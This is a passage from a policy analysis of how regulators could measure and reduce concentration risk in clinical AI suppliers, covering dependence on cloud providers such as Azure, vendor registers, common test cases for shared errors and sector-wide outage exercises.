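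For a one-day failure, $t$ is 1 for all three providers, and the order-drafting model still ranks last. A regulator preparing for short outages would therefore rank the providers differently from one preparing for a permanent withdrawal.

The harm scores are judgments, and nobody has shown that a missing drug warning is ten times as harmful as a missing note. But the drug warning service stays first in the last column unless its score falls from 10 to below 1.2. The order of the other two changes more easily. The order-drafting model would drop to 180, below the note-writing model, if its fallback covered 95% of the work instead of 90%. A regulator could publish the range of values over which its ranking holds, so that readers can tell which results depend on a guess.

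A fallback should count only if someone has tested it. The regulator could set $b$ to zero unless the hospital or vendor has tested it successfully in the past year. This would also give hospitals and vendors a reason to test their fallbacks.

### Why each type of failure needs its own calculation

A backup can protect against one failure and be useless against another. The table below assumes that vendors have tested their backups:

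| Vendor's arrangement | Main cloud goes down | Attackers enter the main cloud | Main model starts making an error | Developer withdraws the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented model in one cloud | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Same model, with a second cloud as backup | Protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Backup model from another developer in the same cloud | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected | Protected |
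| Downloaded model on the hospital's own servers | Protected | Protected | Exposed | Protected |

A single value of $d_{vu}$ would hide these differences, so the regulator needs a separate value for each type of failure. It also needs to change what it counts.

The share of notes or orders that would stop is a good starting point for measuring exposure to an outage. When the risk is a security compromise, it is more useful to count the patients whose data the supplier holds and the hospitals whose records it can alter. An AI scribe that drafts 5% of notes could be connected to 30% of hospitals if most of them are running small trials. Adding a second cloud may increase exposure to a compromise if the vendor keeps copies of recordings in both.

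For a withdrawal, the important number is the time a customer needs to switch minus the notice it receives. With one month's notice, a hospital that took the average 6.6 months to buy a replacement would be without one for about 5.6 months. A vendor replacing its model might need much less time, especially if it had already tested another.

Shared errors need a different calculation because the product keeps running. The regulator would give every product the same test cases. If $w_{vi}$ is 1 when vendor $v$'s product gets case $i$ wrong and 0 when it gets the case right, the share of activity that would go wrong on such a case is

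$$m_i=\sum_v s_v\,w_{vi}$$

Suppose the five scribes with 20% each all make a serious error on 50 of 1,000 cases. If no two fail on the same case, the errors fall on 250 different cases, and $m_i$ never exceeds 20%. If all five fail on the same 50 cases, $m_i$ is 100% for each. The average error rate is 5% either way, but only in the second situation would a patient get the same bad result at every hospital.

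The regulator could report the share of cases on which most of the market fails, which is 0% in one situation and 5% in the other. This avoids the dispute over how much agreement to expect by chance, because a joint error can harm patients whatever its cause. The cause matters when the regulator has to decide whether buying from a different developer would help.

### A register that vendors fill in

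In finance, each company reports its own supply chain, but this approach would be wasteful for clinical AI. If each of the 6,561 US hospitals counted in the Emory study used five AI products and described each product's suppliers, the regulator would receive almost 33,000 descriptions, most of them repeating the same vendors' answers.

Hospitals could instead report only which products they use, what they use them for, at which sites and how often. Each vendor would file one description of its suppliers and update it after a change. The vendor would name the supplier, model version and cloud region for each step in producing a note or recommendation, and state what happens if that step fails. It would also report how long it keeps patient data, how much notice its suppliers must give and when it last tested its backup.

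The register would need to include models that vendors download and run themselves, which privacy documents leave out. It would also have to link subsidiaries to their parent companies, or a regulator might treat Nuance and Microsoft as independent suppliers.

Under DORA, companies list subcontractors only for functions they consider critical or important, a weakness that health regulators should avoid. Most hospitals could reasonably rate an AI scribe as unimportant because their clinicians can type notes themselves. The scribe's model supplier would then be missing from the register, even if it supported 80% of the country's AI-drafted notes. Regulators should require a short description for every product above a certain number of users, however hospitals rate it.

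### Checking the register against real failures

Vendors may not know how their products will behave when a supplier fails, but their answers can be checked against incident reports. If a register listed Dragon Copilot as fully dependent on Azure OpenAI, the lack of any reported problem with Dragon Copilot during the Azure OpenAI errors of 29 May 2026 would be a reason to ask Microsoft whether that dependence was overstated.

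For this to work, reports need a common format that records when the fault started and ended, which function stopped, how many users were affected and what the upstream cause was. The Financial Stability Board has developed such a format, called FIRE, for financial firms. A health version could give all reports of the same upstream fault a shared reference number, so that reports from 40 hospitals about one Azure failure would not be counted as 40 separate failures.

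Automatic checks would catch faults that nobody reports. Scanning hospitals' internet addresses helps detect EHR failures but can miss a fault in a cloud service. A regulator could instead send a short recording of an invented consultation to every scribe at regular intervals and measure how long the note takes. Checking 12 scribes every 15 minutes would require sending 1,152 recordings a day. The same recordings could reveal a change in the notes' quality after an unannounced model update, although one consultation would cover very few kinds of error.

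### Common test cases

Measuring shared errors would require a larger set of cases. It should include situations where mistakes are dangerous, such as dose changes, and patients whom training data may represent poorly. Even if testers find no case among 300 chosen at random that most of the products get wrong, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1%. Testers therefore need either many cases or cases chosen for their difficulty.

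The regulator would have to keep most of the test cases secret and replace some each time it ran the tests, because vendors could train their products on cases they knew. It would also need to repeat the tests when a vendor changed its model. For open-ended notes, clinicians would have to agree on what counts as a serious error before they saw any results.

Ontario officials have already tested 20 AI scribes and may have the records needed to calculate how often the products failed together.

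### Exercises that test all the backups at once

A backup that works for one vendor may not work for several at the same time. Suppose the four scribe vendors that depend on provider A have each successfully tested a switch to provider B. Provider B normally handles 20% of the market's notes and has spare computing capacity for another 20%. If provider A failed, all four vendors would send provider B their notes at once, 80% of the market's total, and it could take only a quarter of them.

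A sector-wide exercise can reveal correlated exposure. The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of firms' ability to keep operating, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate their response to several cybersecurity incidents at once. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

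In health, a first exercise could take place on paper. The regulator would ask vendors to suppose that a model provider had failed for two days and to calculate how much extra capacity they would request from their backup providers. The regulator could then compare those requests with the capacity the backup providers said they had.

Clinics in one region could go further with a practical exercise, switching off their AI scribes for a morning and measuring how many notes remained unfinished, how much longer patients waited and how many visits had to be cancelled. The exercise should exclude urgent care at first and stop if waits become unsafe. For products that draft orders or give warnings, a simulation with invented patients would be a safer start.

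Exercises would also show who makes decisions. A cloud company, three scribe vendors and 200 hospitals might all wait for someone else to say whether it was safe to reconnect. The FCA, one of the three regulators in the UK's financial regime, lists better coordination during major incidents as one of the regime's aims.

### Cost and who should pay

Direct oversight of suppliers needs specialist staff. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU's initial team at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each of the 19 companies. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of their regime (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

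A health regulator could begin with a register, which would cost much less than overseeing suppliers directly. The regulator could also keep its questions short. One financial authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited its simple questions, and members of the Financial Stability Board suggested limiting surveys to a few high-value questions. For clinical AI, asking vendors which suppliers they can't work without would probably be more useful than asking hospitals 50 questions about governance.

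Common tests and exercises would cost more, because they take clinicians' time. The regulator could reserve them for products with large exposures or high harm scores. It might charge vendors according to their revenue, so that a small company would pay less than Microsoft. Vendors could pass these fees on to hospitals, but hospitals that now test the same scribe separately would have less testing to do.

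### Keeping the map from attackers

A complete map of clinical AI suppliers would show criminals which company to attack to disrupt the most hospitals, and which hospitals had no working backup. Vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since knowing which models they use and what they pay for them could help competitors.

Keeping everything secret would be excessive. The EU and UK publish the names of critical suppliers to finance, and attackers already know that many organisations rely on AWS and Microsoft. The greater danger is revealing obscure suppliers, such as a small company that checks logins for several AI scribes, or linking named hospitals to weaknesses. A regulator could publish the HHI for each layer and the number of suppliers above a set level of exposure, while keeping the detailed register confidential.

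Hospitals would still need some of the private information. The regulator could tell a hospital whether its main scribe and its backup share a supplier, without naming other customers. It could also warn a vendor that its backup provider had promised the same capacity to several others.

The register would become a target for attackers, so the regulator should keep patient data out of it, restrict access to the full map, and store details of untested fallbacks separately from the list of suppliers. Staff would also need a copy they could read during a cloud outage.

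### Why national figures aren't enough

A national measure of exposure can hide a dangerous local exposure. In the earlier example, 1,000 hospitals each treat 100 patients a day and have room for 10 more. Suppose the hospitals are divided equally among ten regions, and patients can travel only within their region. A supplier that serves 5% of the hospitals fails, and those hospitals can't treat anyone.

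If five of those hospitals are in each region, 500 patients per region need a new place and the other 95 hospitals there have room for 950, so everyone gets care. If all 50 are in the same region, 5,000 patients need a place but the remaining hospitals there have room for only 500, so 4,500 go without. National exposure is 5% in both cases.

That example fits the failure of an EHR or another essential system better than the failure of a scribe. The regulator should still calculate exposure for each area within which patients can realistically travel. That area may differ for emergency and routine care.

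The available data are poorly suited to measuring correlated exposure. The Emory study recorded adoption by health system, not by hospital, and revenue estimates usually cover a whole country. Hospitals would have to report use at each site. Publishing regional results could also breach confidentiality, because in an area with only two hospitals, a supplier's share could reveal who its customer is.

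### What a regulator could calculate now

Public information is enough for a rough estimate. Microsoft, Ambience and Nabla all use Azure, and Menlo estimates that together they had 50% of US scribe revenue in 2025. The remaining vendors either haven't named all their suppliers or don't appear in the disclosures covered earlier. If revenue is a fair guide to activity and each of the three vendors would stop without Azure, at least 50% of activity depends on Azure. If all the other vendors also depend on it, the figure is 100%.

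That range is wide, but the regulator could eliminate most of it by asking two vendors. Abridge had 30% of revenue, so a clear answer from it would narrow the range by about 30 percentage points. An answer from Suki would narrow it by another 10, leaving a gap of about 10. Surveying dozens of tiny vendors would tell the regulator much less.

The lower limit may be slightly too high, because Nabla has a partial backup for Azure's speech recognition. The estimate also combines revenue from 2025 with disclosures from several years. It would still be more informative than the vendor HHI. In the earlier example where Epic wins 19% of the market and the other vendors shrink in proportion, the vendor HHI falls, as if the market had become safer. But Epic's scribe also depends on Azure, so the minimum share resting on Azure rises from 50% to

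$$19+0.81\times50\approx60\%$$

Past outages can provide better values of $d_{vu}$ than vendors' own estimates. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and prices, which suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT. A health regulator could study the Azure OpenAI fault of 12 February 2026 in a similar way if EHR companies supplied daily counts of the notes each scribe filed.

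The analysis would compare the notes filed while the fault lasted with those filed at the same hours on the previous four Thursdays. If one scribe normally filed 10,000 notes in that time but filed only 2,000 during the fault, its estimated dependence would be 80%. If another filed its usual number, it probably had a working backup or didn't use the affected service. One outage isn't enough to establish current dependence, because a vendor may have changed its suppliers since, but several would show which products tend to fail together.

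EHR companies may resist sharing these counts, especially if they sell a competing scribe. Many regulators would have to rely on voluntary disclosure at first. NHS England could start with the suppliers in its registry of self-certified scribes and ask each one which models, speech recognition services and cloud regions its product can't work without. In the United States, HHS could ask the same question of the few vendors with most of the market, and ask large health systems how many visits each product handles. For products that draft orders or give warnings, it should also ask how clinicians would find out that the product had stopped working.
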